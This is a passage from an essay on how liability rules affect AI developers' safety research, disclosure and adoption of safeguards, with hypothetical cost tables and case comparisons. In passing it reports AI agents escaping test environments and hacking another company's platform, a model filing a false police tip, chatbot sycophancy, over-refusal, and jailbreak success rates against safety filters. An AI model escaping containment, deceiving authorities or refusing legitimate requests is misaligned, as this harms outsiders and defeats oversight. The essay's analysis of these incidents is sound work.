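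OpenAI's newest safeguard addresses danger that builds up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, and training that helps ChatGPT use earlier context. Safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant. Users showed no meaningful preference for everyday chats without the notes, which weakens any argument that the safeguard would make the product worse.

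The 50 percent figure doesn't show how far unsafe responses fell, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. Unsafe responses would have fallen by a third if safe ones rose from 40 to 60 percent of the total, but by three-quarters if safe ones rose from 60 to 90 percent. A plaintiff would need the original rates and could demand them in discovery.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude using accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered help and kept offering it even if they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer them to someone else. A rival's crisis banner can therefore be a feasible improvement without making the whole product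 safe.

### A safeguard with a published cost

Developers rarely publish what a safeguard costs to run, but Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users write and what Claude replies. The filters are meant to stop people from bypassing Claude's safety training to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what it allows and forbids.

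In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant.

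The successor needs far less extra computing because its first stage reuses calculations the model has already made and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computing and a 0.05 percent refusal rate on harmless requests during a month of real use. Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

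A plaintiff can't transfer these results directly to a chatbot that encourages delusions, because a request for help with a weapon is easier to define than a conversation that is slowly making someone worse. But the figures undermine a general claim that filtering must be expensive or must annoy many customers. They also show how quickly the feasibility of a safeguard can change. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year running its chatbot. A filter with the first version's overhead would cost it $711 million a year, and one with the successor's overhead would cost $30 million.

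### When a safeguard is worth its cost but a plaintiff cannot prove causation

Take the $30 million filter and suppose that it watches for distress. All the figures in this calculation are hypothetical. Without the filter, the company expects its chatbot to contribute to 20 serious injuries a year at an average loss of $5 million, or $100 million in all. Under Hand's formula from *Carroll Towing*, it owes the precaution if the losses prevented exceed the cost. If r is the share of injuries the filter would prevent, that means

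$30 million < r × $100 million

The break-even point is therefore 30 percent. To prove causation, a plaintiff whose only evidence is the filter's overall success rate, r, needs r to be above 50 percent, because r is also the chance that the filter would have prevented his injury.

| Injuries prevented | Losses prevented | Does the company owe the filter? | Does the rate alone prove causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
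| 25% | $25 million | No | No |
| 30% | $30 million | Break-even | No |
| 40% | $40 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $60 million | Yes | Yes |

If the filter would prevent between 30 and 50 percent of the harm, the company is negligent for leaving it out, but a typical plaintiff relying on that rate alone would lose. At 40 percent, the filter would have spared eight of the twenty people, but nobody can tell which eight. If all twenty sue, each has a 40 percent chance of being one of the eight, so all twenty lose. The company saves $30 million and pays nothing for $40 million of preventable harm. At 60 percent, all twenty can prove causation, and the company pays $100 million although the filter would have prevented only $60 million of the harm.

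A cheaper safeguard widens this gap. If the filter cost $10 million, the company would have a duty to install it if it were more than 10 percent effective, but plaintiffs would still need it to be more than 50 percent effective to prove causation. If it cost more than $50 million, the gap would disappear, because any filter effective enough to be worth buying would also be effective enough to prove causation. If needless interruptions did another $10 million of harm to users and the business, the break-even point for the original filter would rise from 30 to 40 percent.

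If injuries fell in the same proportion as undesirable answers did in the clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the reductions of 39 and 42 percent would both lie between these thresholds. The 52 percent reduction for suicide and self-harm would be just above 50 percent, but that comparison covered only 630 responses, so the two-point margin could easily be due to chance.

A plaintiff can overcome the gap by showing that his case was not typical. Suppose ten of the twenty people had long conversations full of warning signs, where the filter works 70 percent of the time, and ten had short conversations, where it works only 10 percent of the time. The average is still 40 percent, but someone in the first group can prove causation. A study that reports results by conversation length or type of crisis therefore helps him much more than one that gives only an average. The Raines' record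 of 377 flagged messages could serve the same purpose. A plaintiff who cannot distinguish his case would need a court as lenient about causation as the one in *Zuchowicz*.

### From unsafe replies to injuries

The calculation depends on r, the share of real injuries prevented, and none of these publications measures it. Sharma and Wei counted sycophantic answers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly counted unsafe or inappropriate answers, often in conversations they had chosen because models were likely to fail. A safeguard that removes 65 percent of unsafe answers may prevent a much smaller or larger share of injuries.

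Suppose that a distressed man reaches fifty dangerous moments in three months of conversation with a chatbot. At each one, the chatbot has a 10 percent chance of replying unsafely, and a safeguard cuts that to 3.5 percent, a reduction of 65 percent. For simplicity, assume that one reply does not affect the next.

If a single unsafe reply is enough to cause the injury, the safeguard lowers the chance of injury from 99.5 percent to 83 percent, preventing only about 16 percent of injuries. If the injury takes five unsafe replies, which gradually convince the man that his family is plotting against him, the safeguard lowers the chance from 57 percent to 3 percent, preventing about 95 percent of injuries. At the costs in the earlier example, the company would have no duty to adopt the safeguard in the first case. In the second, the company would be negligent to leave it out, and the man could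 prove causation from the prevention rate alone.

Safety tests do not provide the evidence about how conversations harm people that is needed to choose between these two accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, and suggests interviewing users afterwards. Interviews would miss anyone who had died or stopped using the chatbot, and would have trouble counting people who gave up on getting help because of a clumsy refusal.

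A company could compare injuries before and after it introduced a safeguard, but it would need a reliable way to learn of them, and serious injuries may be too rare to give a clear answer. A safeguard that prevents 40 percent of injuries could reduce the count from 20 in one year to 12 in the next, but with so few injuries, a drop of that size could easily happen by chance.

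## The case that liability leads laboratories to publish less

AI developers are in the best position to learn how often chatbots injure people, because they have the conversation records. But they may also have to pay damages if they find that injuries are common. Legal scholars writing about toxic chemical lawsuits described this conflict of interest decades ago, and the same reasoning suggests that AI companies will do and publish less research than they should.

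### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

In the 1990s, no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blamed this partly on the rule that an injured person must prove causation. Someone who develops cancer twenty years after working with a chemical has to show that the chemical can cause that cancer. The proof comes from animal experiments or large human studies, which hardly any plaintiff can afford. The government had tested only 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies nominated, and each study took six to eight years. If the manufacturer did no research either, the injured person usually had no proof to support a case.

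Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance" and paired it with a "penalty for knowledge", because a manufacturer that tested its product might discover a danger and so supply the missing proof. Some courts protected a company whose testing was state of the art, but plaintiffs usually chose where to sue, and nobody could say in advance how much testing was enough. Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998) put the cost of a basic test on bacteria at under $10,000 and the average cost of developing and testing a new drug at $231 million. A company whose testing fell slightly short of the standard lost its protection, and the plaintiff could still use its results.

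Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion in a 1997 article, which Ramakrishnan cites to explain why a company may decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose". Berger and Wagner both proposed that plaintiffs should no longer have to prove causation when a manufacturer had failed to test properly. Pierce thought this would be disastrous because a cancer patient could sue the makers of his coffee and orange juice, which both contain chemicals that cause cancer in animals. But Pierce accepted that the existing rules deter testing, though he added that nobody can know how much harm this does.

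Liability was not the only deterrent to toxicity testing. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, points out that thorough testing is expensive, that a manufacturer cannot easily profit from the results, and that federal chemicals law discouraged testing. The low rate of testing therefore can't show how much lawsuits contributed to it.

### How the argument applies to AI

If a developer tests its chatbot and finds that it encourages delusions, the results help a plaintiff prove that the chatbot can cause harm and that the company knew, and proof that it knew makes punitive damages possible. The company can cite its testing as evidence of care, but Ramakrishnan argues that the same record gives plaintiffs' lawyers more to attack. Bad publicity already gives companies a reason not to look for faults, and the prospect of lawsuits gives them another.

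He expects the problem to be worse in AI than in other industries, partly because regulators do less to counteract it. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods answer to federal agencies that can demand tests, disclosures or recalls, but AI developers have no comparable regulator. The contrast with chemicals is weaker than he suggests, at least historically, since Lin found that the federal statute did not require toxicity testing. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. But these protocols concern catastrophes, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and give a company little reason to study whether its chatbot worsens users' loneliness.

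The public also depends heavily on AI companies for knowledge about their models. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to a Stanford report that Ramakrishnan quotes. Independent evaluators need the companies' cooperation to get access to the models, and many evaluators used to work at those companies. If a developer stops looking for a danger, outsiders may be slow to find it. Wagner (2004) adds in *Commons Ignorance* that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

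Strict liability would still give developers a reason to avoid evidence of causation, and probably a stronger one, since the plaintiff would have little else to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that a criminal could use for a cyberattack. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, its logs may show who used it. If the developer gives the model away for anyone to run, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The causation rule therefore rewards developers for giving the model away, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury can at least hold that choice against the developer.

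The argument fits some chatbot injuries much better than others. Wagner confined it to latent harms, such as cancers that appear years after exposure, and acknowledged that it may not hold for harms that appear immediately. The man in the example has a record of what the chatbot told him in the three months before his suicide attempt, and outside researchers can test a chatbot by sending it messages. He therefore needs the company's research much less than a cancer patient needs research from the maker of a chemical.

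A woman who gradually loses touch with her friends over three years of talking to a chatbot is in a position more like the cancer patient's. Loneliness has many causes, and isolating the chatbot's part would require following many users over time. The company has the best data for this and, by Wagner's reasoning, a motive not to study it. Companies can act against that motive, as OpenAI did when it published its study linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness.

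Whether a company saves money by not researching a risk depends on how likely plaintiffs are to win without that research. This table uses the same hypothetical $30 million filter, which would prevent 40 percent of twenty injuries that cost $5 million each. The plaintiffs' chances of winning are also invented, and the calculation assumes that every injured person sues and that the study costs nothing.

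| What the company does | Cost of filter | Injuries | Each plaintiff's chance of winning | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never studies the problem | $0 | 20 | 20% | $20 million |
| Studies it and adopts the filter | $30 million | 12 | 20% | $42 million |
| Studies it and does nothing | $0 | 20 | 50% | $50 million, plus any punitive damages |

The company saves $22 million by not studying the problem, compared with studying it and adopting the filter, even though the filter would prevent more harm than it costs. But if plaintiffs become better at proving their cases without the company's help, and their chance of winning against a company that never studied the problem passes 42 percent, the company does better to study it and adopt the filter.

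### Research on hazards and research on remedies

Wagner, Berger and Ramakrishnan focus mainly on research that reveals a danger. A paper that tests a remedy also gives a plaintiff evidence that a safer design was feasible, especially if the company ran the experiment on its own chatbot. In Texas and Alabama, an injured person needs to show a reasonable alternative design to reach a jury, so such a paper could determine whether there is a trial. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has at least as much reason to keep quiet about remedies as about hazards.

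An AI developer has less reason than a chemical company to avoid safety research. A cancer study seldom gives a chemical company anything it can sell, but a method that makes a chatbot flatter users less may also improve the product. In California, the developer may also need the research for its own defence, because *Barker* requires it to justify its design, which would be hard if it had never tried an alternative.

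Liability could also affect which results a company publishes. Suppose a company tests two methods. The first barely reduces dangerous replies and makes the chatbot refuse a tenth of harmless requests. The second halves dangerous replies with almost no drawbacks, but the company has not adopted it. The company's lawyers would be glad to publish the first result but would worry about publishing the second. If developers chose what to publish with lawsuits in mind, failures would be overrepresented in the literature, and safeguards would look less feasible than they are. Juries would then rely on that literature to decide what a careful developer should have done.

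A company might instead hold back a successful result until its product used the method, and then publish the result as evidence of its own care. If that took eight months, other developers would go without the method for that long. Someone injured by a rival's chatbot during those months could not use the paper to show what the rival should have known.

### What a company risks by studying, publishing and adopting

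Suppose a remedy would work on the company's own chatbot. The company decides whether to study the remedy, whether to publish the results and whether to adopt it. It cannot publish a study it never did, which leaves six combinations.

| The company's choices | What helps an injured person | What helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Does not study or adopt it | Outside research, rivals' safeguards and the failure to test | No internal findings to hand over |
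| Adopts it without a study, for example by copying a rival | Any side effects the company failed to check | Fewer injuries; evidence that it kept up with its industry |
| Studies it, keeps the results private and does not adopt it | Through discovery, proof of knowledge and feasibility, and signs of concealment | No paper for a complaint to quote |
| Studies it, keeps the results private and adopts it | Through discovery, proof of what it knew before it acted | Fewer injuries; researchers who can testify to its care |
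| Studies it, publishes the results and does not adopt it | Public proof of knowledge and feasibility | Openness; any drawbacks the study measured |
| Studies it, publishes the results and adopts it | Published failure rates for the older version | Fewer injuries; a public record of care |

Publishing a remedy without adopting it carries the most legal risk of the public positions a company can take. Any injured user's lawyer can quote the paper in a complaint, before discovery begins. If managers approved its publication, the paper also helps prove that people in authority knew of the remedy, though not necessarily anyone senior enough to justify punitive damages in California. The company's best protection is a good reason for not adopting the remedy, preferably stated in the paper. If its researchers reported there that the remedy made the chatbot refuse one in ten harmless requests, the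 company would have made its argument about over-refusal before anybody sued.

If a company doesn't publish its results, a plaintiff can't cite them in the complaint but can still obtain them in discovery. Jurors who learned that the company had found a working remedy, hidden it and not used it would probably judge the company more harshly than if it had published. A company that withholds its results is therefore relying on no case getting that far.

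Employees may also speak up before any court order. Bernard and Hendrix report that recent state suits against OpenAI cite whistleblowers' warnings. By June 2026 Florida had sued the company, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

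A company that wants to leave no evidence must therefore avoid doing the study at all, which is the outcome Wagner feared. But that is also legally risky. Under *Borel*, courts can presume that a manufacturer knows the published research in its field, and a jury may think it careless in itself not to test a product in which millions of people confide.

The company is best protected against claims over future injuries if it both publishes and adopts the remedy. But the paper will still contain failure rates for the earlier version, which people harmed by that version can use as evidence. A company with hundreds of millions of past users may therefore prefer to adopt the remedy and say little about it.

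### Safety claims and warnings as evidence

Companies' public reassurances about safety can also lead to lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states say it put up a façade of safety, and their examples include an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Florida's complaint in June had opened by contradicting OpenAI's page on parental controls.

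The eight states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. The sums at stake could be large. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

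The states rely largely on consumer protection law, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers, without proving that a safer design existed. Publishing less would not protect a company from the charge of hiding known risks. The company would do better to publish measured results along with their limitations, as a good system card does. A scorecard showing only that a model passed is riskier. These suits therefore discourage companies from making reassuring claims more than from publishing research.

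Legal action over accidents makes it riskier for laboratories to be open about them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into another company's online platform. The Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI in August, accusing it of running an experimental model without reasonable controls. They asked it to stop "all tests that led to this hacking" until it showed that it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The October suits cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident, and Iowa added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Another developer that has an accident during testing may now reasonably fear that describing it will bring demands to stop the tests. But a company can't expect to keep an accident quiet once it has affected outsiders.

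In November 2026, four nonprofit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. The opening pages of their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* are mostly warnings from the companies themselves and incidents involving their models. The groups cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and the false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

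The groups also cite a safety paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The researchers wrote it to propose ways of reducing the danger, but the groups quote it, by way of a news article, to show that the danger is real and that the company knows about it. Seeing this, a lawyer at another laboratory might well suggest softening the introduction to its next safety paper.

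Some of the groups' evidence comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks, even if its lawyers worry that the disclosure could be used against it in other courts. A company can more easily cut back on interviews and voluntary safety papers. The suit is only a few weeks old, so nobody knows whether a court will accept these warnings as proof of unlawful conduct.

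Lawyers have begun to warn companies about what they write and say. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), who practises at the law firm Hogan Lovells, says that plaintiffs may use internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the care a company owed, turning a commitment to best practice into a "self-imposed duty". She advises companies to keep their policies realistic and to be able to show that they follow them, but does not tell them to stop writing policies. She also says that records of risk assessments and tests may be critical in showing what a company should have foreseen.

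A company that took this advice would make fewer promises but keep testing. The public could still lose something, because outsiders can hold a company to a specific promise, such as OpenAI's commitment to test for sycophancy before each release.

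## The case that liability leads laboratories to adopt more safeguards

A company can control what it publishes about its own chatbot, but not what its rivals publish or which safeguards they install. If rivals address a danger that the company has ignored, its failure to act becomes harder to defend. Supporters of AI liability hope this pressure will start a "race to the top" on safety. Even *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of their proposals, grants that they have a point.

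### How one company's safeguard raises the standard for its rivals

When one developer releases a safeguard or publishes its test results, rivals' engineers and plaintiffs' lawyers can see whether the safeguard works and what it costs. Lawsuits can add to this knowledge. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that litigation is a good way to learn the costs and benefits of precautions, partly because the two sides are opponents with equal amounts at stake.

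Other developers then copy the safeguard, and it starts to become an industry custom. If many or most companies in an industry take a precaution, courts will typically regard leaving it out as strong evidence of negligence, according to RAND's guide *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024). A developer can still choose a different safeguard, provided it is about as rigorous. That freedom is useful because companies are often best placed to find the cheapest way to reduce a risk (Institute for Law & AI, comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, 2025).

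Rivals' safeguards also help to prove that a danger was foreseeable. If several leading developers guard against a particular kind of misuse, another can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. The RAND report therefore suggests that safety-minded developers publicise their new procedures and ask industry bodies to adopt them as formal standards. This can lead an industry to adopt more safeguards than its regulators require. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a company that obeys every regulation can still be negligent for ignoring a safety standard that the rest of its industry follows.

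How soon the pressure begins depends on the legal test. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a few adopters may be enough. Under the professional standard that Choi favours for now, a safeguard would have to become customary first. However, he expects that standard to make good practice easier to see, because AI experts would have to testify about their industry's customs. Ramakrishnan raises the possibility of a much faster rule for catastrophes. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that left out a precaution used by even one comparable company, if the omission plausibly caused the disaster.

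The hypothetical $30 million filter can illustrate how the pressure to adopt safeguards grows. The filter reduces the number of injuries a company's chatbot contributes to from 20 a year to 12, at $5 million each. Suppose a rival publishes its method for building the filter. Other companies can then build it for $20 million, and plaintiffs have better evidence against any company that doesn't. Suppose also that plaintiffs win one in five cases against a company that has the filter. The chances of winning are invented, as before.

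| Stage | Each plaintiff's chance against a company without the filter | Expected cost without the filter | Expected cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built it | 20% | $20 million | $42 million |
| One rival publishes its method and results | 35% | $35 million | $32 million |
| Most rivals use it | 55% | $55 million | $32 million |

Publication makes the filter cheaper to adopt and more expensive to leave out. In this example, the company decides to adopt the filter as soon as one rival publishes, and by the last stage leaving it out would cost an extra $23 million a year. The first row is a problem for the argument, though, because the company that goes first pays $42 million when it could have paid $20 million by leaving the filter out. Liability can therefore explain why other companies adopt a safeguard once it has been published, but it doesn't explain why the first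 company builds it.

### Why a company might go first, and publish

Some companies will build the filter anyway, because they do not want to hurt their users or because they fear bad publicity. Once a company has built it, liability gives it a reason to publish the method. The company pays $42 million, while rivals without the filter pay $20 million each. If it publishes and they adopt the filter, they pay $32 million each, and its disadvantage shrinks from $22 million to $10 million.

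Publishing also creates a dated record of the laboratory's care, which its researchers can later explain to a jury. OpenAI has already used its public scorecard this way. Researchers generally want credit for their work, so a laboratory that forbids publication may lose them to one that allows it.

A company that publishes early can also influence what counts as reasonable, since it chooses which danger to measure, which test to use and what score to call good. This doesn't always benefit the public. A developer with a cheap, mediocre filter has an incentive to describe it as best practice, and if others copy it, industry custom will be mediocre too. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but a plaintiff then has to show what the industry should have done, using research from elsewhere.

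Liability may also change who has influence inside the company. Ramakrishnan argues that under a negligence rule, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that matching or exceeding best practice gives them some protection from ruinous damages. Under strict liability, the lawyer cannot give that assurance, because care is no defence. He expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence as a result, leaving more decisions to businesspeople and programmers who may worry less about the risks.

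His argument concerns disasters too large for the company to pay for. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and lower the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Advanced ones cost $50 million and lower it to 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and lower it to 0.1 percent. Because the company can't lose more than its $5 billion, its expected total cost under strict liability, including the risk of bankruptcy, is $60 million with the basic measures, $75 million with the advanced ones and $205 million with the comprehensive ones, so it chooses the basic ones.

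If a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, a company that takes them faces no risk of liability under a negligence rule. The measures then cost only $50 million, so the general counsel can recommend them on financial grounds. Ramakrishnan thinks the rule also encourages the comprehensive measures, but his figures support that less strongly. Even if a jury would accept nothing less, $200 million is still far more than $60 million. A company that cared only about expected cost would choose the comprehensive measures only if it had more than $30 billion to lose.

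The difference between the two rules is smaller for ordinary chatbot injuries, which a large developer can afford to pay for. Under strict liability, a lawyer can still point out that preventing injuries reduces what the developer has to pay.

### What lawsuits bring into public view

In the 1990s, physicians' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical injuries, a change that would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, suggest that doctors were protecting their reputations, since insurers usually pay damages but cannot restore a reputation. Under strict liability, a court considers only what harm occurred and whether the defendant caused it. In a negligence case, the court also examines what the defendant knew, when it knew, whether it could have prevented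 the harm and how it compares with its peers. That information helps future patients decide whether to go elsewhere.

Bad news hurts a company only if people hear it, believe it and take it as a sign of how the company will behave in future. Jacob and Shapira cite a study of plane crashes in which an airline's share price fell when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the airline's own failings, such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed the weather or ground crew at the airport. Similarly, customers learn little about a chatbot from hearing only that one of its users was hurt, and much more from an email in which a manager rejects a safeguard that two competitors already use.

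Regulators also learn from lawsuits. DuPont released a toxic chemical, C8, for decades while making Teflon, without telling the authorities. A West Virginia farmer who lived next to its plant sued. The case revealed internal documents, and the federal environmental agency eventually regulated C8.

Competitors have a motive to spread such information, but they may hold back if it would damage the whole industry. Airlines with excellent safety records don't advertise them, because passengers would rather not think about crashes. A chatbot company may be equally reluctant to advertise that its product encourages fewer suicides. Customers can punish a careless company only if they have a better alternative, and they may see no point in switching if every large developer faces similar accusations.

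The theory applies whether or not courts call a chatbot a product, since design-defect claims raise much the same questions. Ramakrishnan adds that plaintiffs will look for evidence of wrongdoing even when they do not need it to win, because it can bring them punitive damages. His example is the Raines' allegations about rushed safety testing. Jacob and Shapira acknowledge, however, that their evidence that lawsuits improve behaviour by damaging reputations is only suggestive.

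Settlements are a larger difficulty, because most cases settle and most settlements are confidential. The company pays extra for secrecy, and the plaintiff accepts because they gain nothing from warning strangers. Jacob and Shapira suggest that some number of similar complaints, perhaps five, should trigger the release of basic details about the earlier cases. Even without such a rule, some information comes out, because complaints are usually public and investigative reporters search court records for repeated accusations against the same company. The San Francisco cases have already put dozens of detailed accusations on record.

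A settlement also leaves no ruling for other companies to follow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, a long time in an industry that replaces its models every few months. Developers must therefore guess what courts will require. Fear of long litigation may still lead them to take more care, but it does little to help them choose between a good safeguard and a poor one.

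### Safeguards that do little

A company under pressure to match its rivals may copy only the part of a safeguard that outsiders can see. Suppose it skips the $20 million filter and spends $2 million on a banner that displays a helpline number whenever a user types one of a few obvious phrases. The banner prevents two of the 20 injuries. If jurors think the banner is as good as the rivals' filters, and each plaintiff's chance of winning stays at 20 percent, the banner and the remaining lawsuits cost the company $20 million, compared with $32 million for the filter and the lawsuits that would remain with it.

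The calculation changes if plaintiffs can obtain the company's own tests and show that the banner misses nearly everyone in danger. If their chance of winning rises to 55 percent, the banner costs the company $51.5 million. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance, so the company will install a safeguard that works only if it expects plaintiffs to show fairly often that the banner doesn't.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) calls a related danger "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. It also doubts that judges without technical training can set good rules for AI. Companies' safety frameworks give some support to the worry about paperwork. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American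 and European compliance deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Those deadlines came from regulation, so this is better evidence of how companies respond to legal pressure in general than of how they respond to lawsuits.

Good practices have also been slow to spread. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers could improve substantially by adopting what their leading peers already did. If custom were a powerful force, they would already have adopted more of these practices. However, these frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened, so no injured person has been able to sue over a missing precaution. Safeguards for people in distress would be a fairer test, because that is the area where people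 are suing.

Customers and insurers may be better than juries at telling a real safeguard from a token one. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* suggests that major purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups could build safety criteria into their own checks, which would help spread common standards. An insurer that expects to pay for injuries has good reason to ask for the banner's test results before setting a premium.

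Fear of lawsuits can also make safeguards too restrictive. Doctors who worry about being sued may order unnecessary treatment or turn away high-risk patients. Similarly, a chatbot may refuse requests it should answer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm himself, it will train the model to withhold useful information from everyone else. A negligence rule should lead to less excessive caution, because the developer pays only when giving the answer was unreasonable. But juries make mistakes and trials are expensive even for the winner, so Ramakrishnan accepts that some would remain.

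### When adoption outweighs silence

The pressure to adopt a safeguard depends on whether plaintiffs can prove that other companies use one and that it works. If the leading developers stop publishing, the first row of the table applies to a laggard again, and leaving the filter out is cheaper. The laggard can tell a jury that it knows of no better method, and the plaintiff may have trouble proving otherwise.

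Industry custom can also become less careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken its competitors' incentive to be careful. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. If enough developers did so, a plaintiff could no longer cite those commitments as evidence of what careful companies do.

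Outside research is the best protection against companies withholding safety findings for fear of liability. Universities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have no chatbot customers who might sue them, so they can publish a safeguard without creating evidence against themselves. Their papers strengthen the case against a company that is slow to adopt safeguards, regardless of what the leading companies disclose.

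Academics are less independent than they look. Ramakrishnan says they have powerful reasons to stay on good terms with industry. He cites Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who considers his field "captured by the industry" because technology companies set its agenda and researchers need their community's acceptance to succeed. Such ties may also make it harder for an injured person to find an expert willing to testify against a leading laboratory.

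The threat of discovery matters most for companies that would otherwise install a token safeguard or hide a good one. The threat is credible only if some lawsuits get far enough for plaintiffs to see internal test results.

The last condition is that judges and juries give a company credit for disclosing a fault in good faith. This credit matters most to the company that publishes first, because its paper will contain failure rates for its own product. A company that copies the published safeguard can do so quietly and hardly needs the credit. Suppose publishing raised each plaintiff's chance of winning against the first company from 20 to 40 percent. Its 12 remaining injuries would then cost it another $12 million a year. Publication added the same amount to each rival's costs, so the company would have gained no advantage over them by publishing.

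## What the record shows about lawsuits and disclosure

Nobody seems to have measured how the threat of lawsuits affects what AI companies publish. The closest evidence comes from older industries and from recent suits against social media companies, which made public a good deal of research the companies had kept private. This evidence suggests that lawsuits bring safety information into the open, usually years late. Because research that was never done leaves no record, it is harder to tell whether lawsuits also discourage companies from doing it.

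### Car recalls and chemical tests

Lawyers for injured people can find defects in cars through discovery and by hiring experts to disassemble parts. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied how this work contributes to recalls. According to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue, Reynolds examined six recalls that followed lawsuits, including those of Takata's airbags and General Motors' ignition switches. Recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger than others, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects.

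The General Motors ignition-switch case shows how a lawsuit can uncover a defect. The family of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt hired an engineer, who compared her car's switch with a newer one and found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors issued the recall in 2014, after the family had sued.

The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it looks. A defect in four million cars will injure about four times as many people as the same defect in one million, so somebody is more likely to sue over it. Large recalls would therefore tend to follow lawsuits even if the lawsuits uncovered nothing. The six case histories are more convincing because they trace what the lawyers found. But all six ended in a recall, so they cannot show how many suits uncovered nothing, or how many ended in the confidential settlements that Reynolds lists among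 the obstacles to learning about defects. They also don't count the tests that carmakers avoided because they feared how lawyers might use the results.

Evidence from the chemical industry, where Wagner developed her theory that liability rewards ignorance, shows more clearly that companies stayed silent about risks than why they did. Lin's point about cost and weak regulation could explain much of the missing toxicity research. Companies had also done more research than the public knew. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to cap fines for companies that handed over evidence of serious risks they should already have reported, and companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. They had reason to fear regulators and customers as well as injured workers, so the episode does not show which fear had led them to withhold the studies.

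### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

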